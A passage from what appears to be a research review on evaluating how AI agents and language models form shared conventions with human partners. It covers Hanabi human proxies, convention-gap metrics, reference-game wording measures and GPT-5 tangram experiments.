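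What the model has already read affects what the test measures. If it has memorised a winning plan for one kitchen, the test is spoiled. Learning the H-Group conventions from a website is acceptable, since human players do the same, but the experimenter needs to know about it, because a model that already knows the conventions may appear to have worked them out from its partner's play. To test learning from instructions, the experimenter could write a new system of signals that swaps the familiar meanings, and see whether the model follows the new text or reverts to the old meanings. Reference games allow an easier check, since new pictures are easy to make.

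Shared training data also weakens inter-seed cross-play as a test for language models. Two runs of one model start with identical knowledge, and even models from different companies were trained on many of the same texts. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that people also draw on a common understanding when they meet strangers. That reply is fair if people share the models' common understanding, which only a test with people or something close to them can show.

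### Four kinds of partner

| Partner | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | High for every game | Direct evidence, but only about people like those recruited | Low, since people learn, tire and leave |
| Human proxies | High to build, low to use | Depends on whose games they learned from | High |
| Rule-following bots | Low once somebody has written one | Faithful to the written rules, not to how people bend them | High |
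| Held-out agents | Mostly computing time | Unknown without a comparison with people | High |

Held-out agents are trained agents that the experimenter sets aside for testing. Varying their random seeds, network designs, training methods and amount of training easily produces many different partners. But Chirra and colleagues point out that such partners can be varied and held out without resembling anyone the agent being tested will meet. For example, each might have different habits that no person shares.

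A rule-following bot plays by one set of conventions, which the experimenter can read in its code. A member of the Hanabi community developed the Will-Hanabi bot, which can play by the simplest level of the H-Group conventions. An agent that does well with this bot can follow those conventions in practice, and if an agent does badly, the experimenter can go through the game to find the hint that went wrong. Unlike people, however, the bot will never be careless or inventive.

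A human proxy is a program trained on records of human play. It should include some of people's carelessness and invention, but it may be easier to play with than the people it represents. Biswas and colleagues tested the same four Overcooked agents with proxies and with people. In Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, scores with the proxies were a poor guide to which agent would do best with people. HSP averaged 160 points with the proxies, the best of the four, but only 41 with people, which put it third. COLE tied for last with the proxies at 100 points and came first with people at 76. Most of the participants had never played Overcooked, which probably explains part of the general drop in scores but not the change in order.

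People are the only partners who need no such check, but it still matters which people take part. The Hanabi tests in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) included experts with more than 500 hours of play and volunteers of every level. The groups were small, but the agents generally worked better with the less expert players, and experts did clearly better with other experts. The experimenters had trouble finding enough well-intentioned people and arranging anonymous matches. Advanced players also tend not to care much for the standard two-player game, and many prefer to play with people they know so they can discuss strategy afterwards. So the people with the strongest conventions may be the least interested in playing with strangers.

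### Building proxies from human games

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, which Dizdarević and colleagues launched in 2025, is the most thorough attempt so far to make human-like partners available to everyone. They trained two human proxies for two-player Hanabi on 101,096 games from hanab.live, and two for three-player Hanabi on 46,525 games from the same site.

The first stage is imitation, in which a neural network receives everything a player had seen and done up to some point in a recorded game and learns to predict the player's next move. Pure imitators are brittle because a small mistake takes them into a position that rarely occurs in the records, where they predict badly and make a worse mistake. In three-player games with copies of themselves, the imitators lost all their lives and scored zero about 71% of the time.

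In the second stage, the network improves by reinforcement learning in self-play. Left alone, this would drive it towards private signals, so Dizdarević and colleagues add a penalty for departing from the imitator's style. At each step, training reduces the quantity

L = (1 − λ) × L_game + λ × D(imitator ‖ proxy)

L_game is the usual loss for reinforcement learning, which training lowers in order to raise the score. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much human style counts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a given position, it adds up over all legal moves

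p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the imitator gives to the move and q is the probability that the proxy gives to it. Suppose that the imitator would give a hint 80% of the time and play a card 20% of the time. If the proxy does the same, the divergence is zero. If the proxy reverses the two figures, it is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83, using natural logarithms. The proxy can still make the change if it gains enough points, so the penalty discourages unusual play without forbidding it.

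After this stage, the share of zero scores in three-player games fell to about 0.3%, and the two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points in self-play. The proxies also stayed fairly close to the records of human play. In unseen two-player games, they predicted the human player's exact move 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points below the pure imitators. They gave hints about as often as people did and knew about as much about a card before playing it. These checks compare the proxies with recorded games. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet let people play with them, which they call the ultimate validation.

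Researchers who enter the challenge never receive the proxies themselves. They register their experiment in advance and get one run of 1,000 games over the internet, so they can't adjust an agent until it suits these particular partners. For training they may use 3,079 released games. The first results for two players were:

| Agent | Mean score with the two-player proxies |
|---|---|
| The proxies with each other | 22.76 |
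| Off-Belief Learning, no human games | 21.04 |
| Agent trained to partner an imitator of the released games | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| The proxies' own training method, on the released games only | 12.76 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model, with the H-Group conventions in its instructions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without them | 5.43 |
| Pure imitator of the released games | 2.12 |

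DeepSeek-R1's median score in two-player games was zero with or without the conventions, which means it lost all its lives in at least half of those games. In three-player games it averaged 14.62 with the conventions and 14.38 without them, more than any other entrant, although Off-Belief Learning was not tested with three players. Dizdarević and colleagues could run only 100 games for DeepSeek-R1. The model dates from early 2025, and newer models do far better.

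The main weakness of the challenge is that every recorded player used the H-Group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that these are a collection of techniques that players mix and adapt, not a single strategy. That is true, but the collection still belongs to one community. A family that has played Hanabi at home for years will have its own habits, and testing an agent with the proxies doesn't show how well it would play with that family.

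Off-Belief Learning did best in these results without having seen a human game, so an agent apparently doesn't need to know the H-Group conventions to do well with players who use them. When Chirra and colleagues tested the same method, it averaged 19.70 with the two-player proxies and 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot. One likely reason for the gap is that the proxies respond to the whole history of a game. Dizdarević and colleagues expect them to take account of a partner who is evidently using a different convention. If they do, the proxy does some of the adapting, and a high score shows that the pair played well together but not that the agent knew the convention. Testing with a strict bot as well as a flexible proxy helps to separate the agent's knowledge of the convention from the proxy's adapting.

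### When people score well with a partner they dislike

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, expected people to do better with an agent trained to play with strangers, and to like it more. In their study, 29 adults played three games with such an agent, trained with Other-Play, and three with SmartBot, which follows human-written rules. The partner changed halfway through, and nobody told the participants which was which. They rated the partner and the team after each game, and compared the two partners directly at the end.

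Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in score between SmartBot and the Other-Play agent (p = 0.71), but participants clearly preferred to play with SmartBot. They said they trusted it more, understood it better and felt better understood by it. The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the Other-Play agent markedly lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

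Three participants' results are more striking than the averages. Each reached 24 points out of 25 in at least one game with the Other-Play agent. Over three games with each partner, the first participant totalled 57 points with the Other-Play agent and 28 with SmartBot, the second 68 and 48, and the third 70 and 35. All three still chose the most extreme answer available in favour of SmartBot.

Siu and colleagues suggest that experienced players rely on recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with an unpredictable partner. Other-Play also assumes that the partner is preparing for a stranger, whereas Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. Some participants gave up, including one who remarked, after the agent ignored several hints, that there seemed to be no point in going on. The evidence for equal scores is weaker than the evidence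 about preference, because with 29 participants and decks that varied in difficulty, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a point or two. Still, the experiment would have missed its most important result if it had measured only scores.

A larger Hanabi experiment supports the same conclusion. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, measured a range of agents without human partners and then asked 241 people to play with them. The final team score only weakly predicted which agents people preferred.

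A person's preference for a partner doesn't measure shared conventions, because they may like it for being quick or dislike it for being a machine. More specific questions help. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire about a partner's conduct in a single task, starting from qualities such as making one's intentions visible, being predictable and responding to guidance. A second questionnaire measures whether the person felt part of a team. Both have a version for human partners, so experimenters can also use them with people who played with other people. In three studies with 409 participants, including one study that used a cooperative card game, the answers distinguished better partners from worse ones.

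Players' actions are a third source of evidence, besides scores and ratings. In the Overcooked study by Biswas and colleagues, reward was a poor guide to cooperation unless the kitchen forced the cooks to cooperate. Teams with the agent COLE earned more points when cooperation was optional than when it was forced (76 against 57), but they made fewer than two useful handovers per game in the optional kitchen and more than eleven in the forced one. A handover counted as useful only if the object ended up in a finished soup and did not go back to the cook who had passed it, so passing an onion back and forth did not raise the count. Self-play scores also hid a difference in cooperation, since COLE and HSP both earned 120 points with their own copies in the optional kitchen, but COLE made about ten useful handovers and HSP about two.

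### Disclosure, order and dropout

People who know that their partner is a machine may explain less, forgive less or stop trying sooner. To prevent this, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* gave every player, human or machine, a random username and made its agents pause before each move. An agent paused longer when several moves looked about equally good, as a person might. The pauses also hid that one agent needed more time to compute than the other. Participants in Siu and colleagues' 2021 study knew that both partners were AI agents, but not which kind they were playing with at any moment.

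Whether to tell participants that their partner is an AI depends on what the study is meant to show. Hiding the agent's identity makes the comparison fair if the aim is to find out whether it plays as well with people as another person would. If the aim is to learn how people will get on with a product, they should be told, because they will know when they use it. An experimenter with enough participants can tell only half of them, to measure how much knowing affects the results. Hiding the agent's identity requires ethical approval and an explanation to the participants afterwards.

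The order of partners matters because people improve with practice. In the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, scores were significantly higher in the second set of three games than in the first, whichever agent came second. If everyone had played with SmartBot second, practice would have inflated its scores. Siu and colleagues avoided this by varying the order across participants.

Varying the order in which people play with the agents is not enough to control for learned conventions. Someone who has just learned that one agent uses "red" to mean "discard" may interpret the next agent the same way. This could help with one agent and hurt with another, so the effects would not cancel out. In a reference game, using new pictures for each agent reduces the problem. In Hanabi, it is safer to pair each person with only one agent, though this takes more people.

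Dropout is a subtler problem because it can make a bad partner look good. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, notes that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases the records. Suppose that 100 pairs start a game. Sixty finish with an average of 24 points, and forty leave games that would have ended with an average of 18. The recorded average is 24, but the average across all 100 games would have been 21.6. When an agent annoys people, they abandon more of its worst games, which inflates its recorded average further. The games that Dizdarević and colleagues released include no score below 13, so a proxy trained on records like these has few examples of how people behave when things go wrong.

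Before the test starts, the experimenter should decide how to score unfinished games, and afterwards should report how many people quit playing with each partner. Paying for completed sessions keeps people from leaving, but they can still stop cooperating, as the frustrated participants in the 2021 study did.

### How many pairs

Testing people is slow. Each session in the 2021 study took between one and a half and two and a half hours and yielded six scored games. The drawback of recruiting a few pairs and having each play many rounds is that rounds by the same pair are not independent. Partners who have understood each other so far will probably continue to, and they may also repeat a misunderstanding once they have fallen into it.

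Statisticians describe this likeness with the within-pair correlation, which is 0 if knowing one result from a pair says nothing about its others and 1 if all results from a pair are the same. If any two trials by the same pair are equally alike, then for estimating an average the data are worth

(pairs × trials per pair) ÷ (1 + (trials per pair − 1) × correlation)

independent trials. Take 40 pairs who play 50 trials each, with a correlation of 0.1. There are 2,000 trials, and the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so they are worth about 340 independent trials.

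If matchers in a reference game pick the right picture 80% of the time and the experimenter treats all 2,000 trials as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points. With only 340 independent trials, it is about 4.3 points. An apparent three-point advantage for one agent would look solid under the first calculation but could easily be chance under the second.

More trials from the same pairs hardly help:

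- 40 pairs with 100 trials each: 4,000 ÷ 10.9 ≈ 367
- 80 pairs with 25 trials each: 2,000 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 588

However long the 40 pairs played, their data would be equivalent to at most 40 ÷ 0.1 = 400 independent trials. Doubling the number of pairs and halving their sessions keeps the total number of trials the same but gives a much larger effective sample. Each session must still be long enough for the pair to form a convention. Because pairs change as they learn, neighbouring trials are probably more alike than distant ones, so the formula is only a planning guide.

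An experimenter comparing training methods also needs several agents from each method and should spread the human partners among them. For the Hanabi challenge, Dizdarević and colleagues trained their ordinary self-play agent from a single random seed. A thousand games gave a precise measurement of that agent's performance, but another run of the same method might have produced an agent whose signals suited the proxies better or worse.

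## Measuring whether partners share a convention

Scores are the most common evidence about shared conventions, and the least specific. A low score may mean that the players misread each other, but it does not show which signal went wrong. Experimenters learn more by comparing individual plays or descriptions with what would happen without a convention. To find out whether a convention belongs to one particular pair, they also have to separate the partners from their shared history.

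### Three kinds of score

Suppose that a training method has produced S pairs of agents in separate runs. Let X(i, j) be the average score when one player comes from run i and the other from run j, with both seatings counted equally. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the two standard averages, and the same pattern extends to a set of H human proxies:

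- self-play score = (sum of X(i, i) over all runs) ÷ S
- inter-seed cross-play score = (sum of X(i, j) over all i and j that differ) ÷ (S × (S − 1))
- human-proxy score = (sum of X(i, h) over all runs i and proxies h) ÷ (S × H)

In a grid with one row and one column for each run, self-play is the average of the diagonal cells and inter-seed cross-play is the average of the other cells. With four runs, the grid has four cells on the diagonal and twelve off it.

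Chirra and colleagues measured all three scores for agents that earlier researchers had trained to play two-player Hanabi. They also paired the agents with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows the H-Group conventions. Each row below is based on four agents, and a lost game counts as zero.

| Training method | Self-play | Inter-seed | Human proxies | H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
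| Self-play with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, original version, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, newer version, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

Rewarding agents for varied choices ("high entropy") raised the inter-seed score by almost nine points, so agents from different runs played together about as well as copies do. But the same agents lost more than half their points with the human proxies and over 80% with the bot. The proxies average more than 22 points with their own copies and the bot averages 21.05, so weak partners don't explain the drop.

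The separate runs had evidently settled on signals that the proxies and the bot do not use. Judging by the table, a better inter-seed score also does not necessarily come with a better human-proxy score. The newer version of Off-Belief Learning has a higher inter-seed score than the original, but its human-proxy score is almost five points lower. Ordinary self-play scored higher with the proxies than the high-entropy method did, though the four self-play agents varied so much that the difference could be chance.

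Inter-seed scores are a better guide to what happens when different programmers build the same kind of agent. Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for the card game Yōkai, varying details that two programmers might well choose differently, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded the half whose agents could not play well with their own copies. Agents from the remaining versions averaged 4.89 points with other runs of the same version and 4.85 with runs of different versions. So for this method and this game, changing the seed was about as hard a test as changing the program, though neither tests the agent with a person.

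Wolski and colleagues also found that three of the eight agents from one version were noticeably weaker than the rest. Those three take part in 18 of the 28 possible pairings, so they can pull down the average score even if the other five work well together. Printing the full grid of scores for every pairing lets a reader see this.

### The convention gap

An average score of 11.64 could come from one fatal misreading in half the games or from minor misreadings in every game. To look at individual plays, Fukushima and colleagues compare how often played cards fail with how often they would fail if hints had only their literal meaning.

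For each play, a program works out every hand the player could be holding, given the hints so far and the cards in view, and calculates how likely the chosen card is not to fit. In one of their examples, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a number from 2 to 5. The red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. After subtracting the cards that the player can see elsewhere, eight possible cards remain. Only three of them would fit (one red 2 and two blue 4s), so the literal chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is then

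average literal chance of failure − actual failure rate

in percentage points. Take ten plays by an imaginary pair. Four are of cards that the player has identified completely, with no chance of failure. Four are like the card above, at 5/8 each, and two are even bets. The literal information predicts

(4 × 0) + (4 × 5/8) + (2 × 1/2) = 3.5 failures

or 35%. If only one play actually fails, the failure rate is 10% and the gap is +25 points. The player must have known something that the hints did not literally say.

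Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choice of action conveys nothing beyond its literal content, and the player relies only on what has happened in the game. A partner who picks one of your cards at random and names its colour meets the second condition. In about two million simulated plays with such partners, the gap was −0.01 points.

A positive gap is therefore good evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information, but the partners may not have a convention in Lewis's sense. A partner who simply prefers to point at playable cards also produces a positive gap, and simulated partners of this type produced gaps of up to +15.5 points. To call the signal a convention, an experimenter still has to show that another signal could have served the same purpose.

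A gap near zero also doesn't prove that partners understood only the literal hints, because gains and losses can cancel. When a level-1 agent from the Off-Belief Learning series played with a level-5 agent, the level-1 agent's gap was +0.1 overall, but −19.5 on cards that no hint had touched and +2.5 on cards touched once.

### People and agents on one scale

Off-Belief Learning suits this measure because it produces a series of agents. Training teaches level 1 to read past actions only for their literal content, and each later level may read more into them. Fukushima and colleagues compared five levels, each playing with its own copy, with the human pairs from hanab.live:

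| Players | Literal chance of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The higher levels made riskier-looking plays, yet from level 2 on they failed less than half as often as level 1. People's plays had the highest literal risk of all. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal chance of failure would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card people played.

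The last column does not rank players by skill. These human players had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged fewer points a game, 18.52 compared with 24.16. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit has a gap of zero and never loses a life.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) broke the gap down by situation to find which conventions produce it. The biggest contribution comes from the simple rule that a colour hint marks a card to play now. When people played a card right after a colour hint touched it, their gap was +40.9 points, and level 5's was +40.3. In the situations that people and agents share, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

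People stand out in their use of signals that point to one card but mean another. Suppose that every stack stands at 1 and your partner points out a 3 in your hand, which you cannot play yet. If you both know the convention, you infer that the card in an agreed position, perhaps your newest, is the 2 that has to come first, and you play it although no hint has touched it. Hanabi players call this a finesse. In the human games, Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays of an untouched card right after a colour hint to a different card. The literal chance of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed. Over all plays that followed a colour hint to another card, the gap was +61.3 for people and +13.7 for level 5, and level 5 made such plays about a tenth as often as people did.

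This is much more useful to a designer than a low score, because it identifies a particular signal the agents have not learned. It also helps distinguish a community's conventions from a pair's own. Near-strangers, who met for a single game and hardly appear elsewhere in the records, already had a gap of +22.1, compared with +26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. Most of the understanding therefore existed before the partners met, as expected in a community that teaches its signals.

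A second collection of games, released by Dizdarević and colleagues, gave a gap of +27.62 and almost the same pattern across situations. But both collections come from the same website, so the finding covers only players who use the H-Group conventions.

### What happens when a convention is blocked

A pair might not need a convention even if it accounts for much of the gap. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by blocking a certain kind of play. Whenever a level-5 agent was about to make that play, the program removed the move and the agent took its next choice. Blocking any common play disrupts the game, so they also blocked plays at random, equally often, and compared how much each kind of blocking hurt performance.

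Blocking the eight conventions that contributed most to the gap lowered scores by 1.84 points per game when they were blocked together, but by only 0.77 in total when they were blocked separately. Individually, the conventions seemed to matter little. Blocking the largest contributor lowered scores by 0.39 points per game, but random blocking at the same rate lowered them by 0.27, and the remaining 0.12 is small enough to be chance.

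The agents could use the same information in other ways. When the researchers stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint touched it, the agents made many of those plays a turn later. Plays of cards hinted earlier rose from 34% of the total to 66%, and the score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07. Forbidding the agents ever to play a card they knew only by colour also blocked these delayed plays, and lowered the score by 5.77 points.

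So if an experimenter removes one signal and sees little change, the partners may still have had a use for it. These losses would also probably be smaller if the agents could retrain under the new restriction.

### What a human proxy may leave out

An experimenter can also use the convention gap to check human proxies, which may copy some human conventions and miss others. Fukushima and Puphal trained a plain imitator on 1,700 human games. It lost every game when partnered with a copy of itself, so they paired it with a level-5 agent and measured only the imitator's plays.

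The imitator had learned the common rule about colour hints. When it played its newest card right after such a hint, its gap was +59.9, slightly above level 5's +56.8. It had not learned the rarer human skills. On plays that followed a colour hint to a different card, its gap was −5.7, compared with +61.3 for people. It had also picked up the habit of playing its newest card with no hint on it, but had not learned when to do so, and these plays failed 95.5% of the time.

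Imitators of level 5 matched the pattern of their model more closely as the number of games they learned from grew from 1,858 to 20,000, where the correlation reached 0.967. Dizdarević and colleagues' proxies learned from far more human games, so they may have kept the finesse, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them.

The choice of partner weakens the result somewhat. Level 5 rarely intends a hint about one card to mean another, so even a perfect imitator of people would sometimes see a finesse where there was none. Fukushima and Puphal reply that an imitator of level 5, paired with the same partner, did not make this mistake on untouched cards. But that imitator had never learned to expect a finesse, so the comparison does not settle the question. Pairing the human imitator with people who use the convention would settle it.

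If a human proxy never uses the finesse, an agent that does not understand it will not score lower in the test and will first encounter it when playing with a real person.

### Accuracy, length and wording in reference games

Reference games have no exact literal baseline, because nobody can calculate how likely a matcher is to pick the right picture from "the dancer" alone. Researchers instead track several measures from round to round. Accuracy has to come first, since a short name is useless if the matcher picks the wrong picture. The next measures are the number of words and, where the partners can talk back and forth, the number of turns.

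Fewer words are not enough to show a convention, because a director may be tired or following an instruction to be brief. The words that remain should also come from earlier rounds. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, measure this as

lexical overlap = (content words reused from the last description of the same object) ÷ (content words in the new description)

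where content words exclude words such as "the" and "with". Suppose a director's first description is "tall dancer, leg raised, leaning left", which has six content words. In the second round it becomes "dancer leaning left". All three words are old, so the overlap is 3/3, or 100%. If the third description is "skater leaning", only one of the two words is old and the overlap is 50%.

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, also report lexical overlap, but they divide the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both descriptions (the Jaccard similarity). This gives the step from the first description to the second a score of 3/6, or 50%, even though the director added nothing new. The two measures usually rise and fall together, and Zeng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between them in their own data. But percentages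 from the two studies cannot be compared directly.

A director who repeats the same long description every time gets a perfect score on both formulas. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, pairs of language models always reused at least 60% of their words, yet their descriptions did not get shorter and their accuracy fell. Researchers should therefore always report overlap together with length and accuracy.

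Word novelty measures change in wording instead of overlap. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) count the words a director has inserted or substituted since the previous description, ignore dropped words, and divide by the length of the previous description. If "dancer leaning left" becomes "skater leaning", there is one substitution, so the novelty is 1/3. Shortening a description doesn't raise the score, but reordering its words does, whereas the overlap formula of Zeng and colleagues ignores order.

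Hua and Artzi count exact words rather than meanings because a change of wording can break a convention even when the meaning stays the same. If two people have settled on "the car" for a picture and one switches to "the automobile", the listener may have to stop and think. A program that compares meanings would treat the two phrases as nearly identical.

Jones and colleagues also check whether partners learn from their results by comparing how closely a description resembles the previous one after a success and after a failure. Partners who learn should keep names that worked and change those that failed. In human pairs, descriptions were significantly more similar to the previous one after a success.

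Response time could also indicate a shared convention, since a matcher who knows what "the dancer" means should choose faster than one who has to work it out, but it is hard to interpret. Zeng and colleagues timed whole rounds and found a correlation of only 0.51 between duration and number of words. They attributed this partly to reading time and interface delays. A model's computing time would add more noise. It would be better to time only the human matcher, from the moment the description appears, and to compare descriptions of similar length.

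It is worth checking that people form conventions in a game before using any of these measures on a machine that plays it. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) did this for a text-only reference game and found the expected human trends. Without this check, a model's lack of change over repeated rounds might only mean that the pictures or words were too easy to identify for a convention to help.

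### Testing whether a convention belongs to the pair

A pair might pass every test described so far without having formed a convention together. If the picture looks like a dancer, everybody may end up calling it "the dancer". Researchers can check for this by pairing one of the participants with a new partner.

Pairing an agent with a different agent instead of its own copy can show exactly where their ways of playing conflict. Fukushima and Puphal paired a level-5 Hanabi agent with a level-1 agent. Level 5 failed on 13.3% of the plays it made right after a colour hint, compared with about 1% when it played with its own copy, apparently because it took hints to mean "play this" when level 1 had not chosen them for that purpose. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scores with its own copy.

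A partner's habits also affect how people play. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed an older experiment in which each game randomly paired a person with one of three Hanabi agents. Full and Intentional choose hints to prompt a particular action from the person, while Outer just gives informative hints. People's convention gap was +24.1 with Full, +20.2 with Intentional and +6.2 with Outer, although they took similar literal risks with all three. All 22 participants who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. Since these were the same people, the difference must come largely from what their partner's hints conveyed.

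These swaps replace one style of play with another, so they show that style matters. They cannot be used to detect a pair convention, which depends on the partners' shared history. To test for one, the original partner and the replacement should differ only in their history.

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) approximates a test for shared conventions by recombining transcripts of finished games into imaginary pairs. Each imaginary pair combines rounds from two different real pairs who were describing the same target at about the same point in their sessions, with a similar number of turns and, nearly always, the same outcome. Both partners have seen the shape before, but not with each other. If real partners use the same words only because the shapes suggest them, the imaginary partners should match just as well.

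The human transcripts came from 42 pairs who played 3,288 rounds of a spoken game with 20 abstract shapes. The machine transcripts came from 45 pairs of GPT-5 models that played 905 rounds in text. Shuffling produced 21 imaginary human pairs and 20 imaginary model pairs. The researchers grouped near-equivalents such as "angular shape" and "angled form", then measured how often a turn contained an expression that both members of the pair had used.

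For people, about one turn in five contained a common expression in real pairs. The odds of this (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) were 6.85 times higher in real pairs than in imaginary ones, which implies a rate of roughly one turn in 28 in imaginary pairs. For GPT-5, 97.9% of turns contained a common expression in real pairs and 98.2% in imaginary pairs. The odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.61, so the data do not show a clear difference between real and imaginary pairs.

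Description length showed the same pattern. Between the first and second time a shape was the target, people cut their descriptions from 29 words to 15 on average, while GPT-5's went from 72 to 69. GPT-5 still succeeded in 95% of rounds, so it would have looked like an excellent partner on a test that measured only success and shared vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models coordinate without forming conceptual pacts. The evidence that the models lack short names is strong, but the evidence that their wording doesn't depend on the partner is weaker, because the measure only checked whether two speakers had any wording in common. A GPT-5 turn runs to about 59 words or word fragments, against 7 for a person, so even models that were never partners will nearly always share some wording. When the researchers counted how much wording was shared in each round, real model pairs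 shared modestly more than unpaired models in the middle rounds.

The models also had less chance to develop names. Their sessions ended as soon as one of them mentioned a forbidden label, so each shape came up 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people.

The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated in the human data. Real pairs had about 78 rounds to pick up each other's expressions, while the imaginary pairs had fewer than ten. The shuffling also had to leave out the 31% of human rounds in which the matcher chose without speaking, and pair conventions were probably working best in some of those rounds.

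Shuffled transcripts can show whether partners talk alike, but not whether a stranger would have understood them. A live version of the test would answer that. After several rounds, the director's next descriptions would go to the original matcher and also to a matcher who has had just as much practice with the same pictures and somebody else. The partner-specific part of their success is

accuracy of the original matcher − accuracy of the equally practised stranger

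If the original matcher is right 95% of the time and the stranger 70%, the pair's own history accounts for the 25-point difference. If both are right 95% of the time, the descriptions may be excellent but would have worked for anyone with the same practice. Adding a third matcher who has never seen the pictures would show how much of the stranger's success came from that practice.

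## How language models do when they can talk with a person

Two people who repeatedly describe odd shapes to each other usually become briefer and more accurate within half an hour. Two copies of a language model can become more accurate than people, but their descriptions stay long unless someone tells them to be brief. When a person was paired with a general-purpose model, the pair's accuracy improved modestly in one experiment and fell steeply in another.

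### What people do

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran the classic version of the reference game with eight pairs of students. An opaque screen separated the partners, and each had cards showing the same 12 tangrams, figures that combine seven simple shapes in different ways. The matcher had to put the cards in the director's order, and the two could talk as much as they liked. They played six rounds, with a new order each time. Directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and the error rate was only 2%.

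One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round this became "the person ice skating that has two arms", and by the fourth it was "the ice skater".

Matchers helped make these names. One director struggled to describe a figure that seemed to be carrying something, and the matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used the matcher's description in the next round. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners try to minimize their joint effort, not just the speaker's. Offering a rough description at once and letting the matcher ask questions can take less combined effort than stopping to work out a perfect one. Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last.

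By the last round, 77% of the references relied only on a likeness, such as a skater or a rabbit, and only 19% contained any geometry. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs think a likeness saves effort because it organizes the whole figure. Someone who accepts "ice skater" also knows which part is a leg, and doesn't have to put the figure together from a list of triangles.

Tiredness alone probably doesn't explain why people shorten their descriptions. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) studied 151 pairs who played by typing. Five tangrams were targets in every block of the game, and five others were targets only once, at different points. If people were just tired, they should have described a figure that first came up late in the game as briefly as a repeated one. But descriptions shortened much more for the repeated figures, and accuracy improved only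 for those figures.

The same experiment shows that a pair's convention for one object can affect how they describe others. Before the game, each player separately described 20 other tangrams, and afterwards the partners described them again. Their descriptions had become more alike, even though they had never discussed these figures. The average rise in similarity was small, 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. The evidence that repetition caused this rise is also weaker than the evidence for the main result. Ji and colleagues put the probability of a larger rise for figures that resembled the repeated ones at 94%, but the interval around the estimated difference reaches zero. They found clearer evidence that the more a new figure resembled one from the game, the closer a player's new description stayed to the names used in the game.

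When two people agree to call a figure "the man", they probably also agree a little on how to see similar figures. A machine that stored only a list of pictures and their names would miss this part of the convention.

### GPT-5 with people and with itself

Jones and colleagues had GPT-5 play a typed tangram game in October 2025, with its reasoning effort set to "low". Each pair played 50 rounds in five blocks, and each of ten human-like figures was the target once per block. The partners took turns as director. The director sent one description, the matcher picked a figure, and both then saw the target and the matcher's choice. Jones and colleagues kept data from 109 students, who were not told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

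| Pair | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy by the end | Words at the start | Words by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20 | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 |

The mixed pairs were right more often than the 10% expected from random guessing, so they understood each other to some extent. They also improved significantly on every measure. But after 50 rounds they were still less accurate than pairs of people had been in the first ten.

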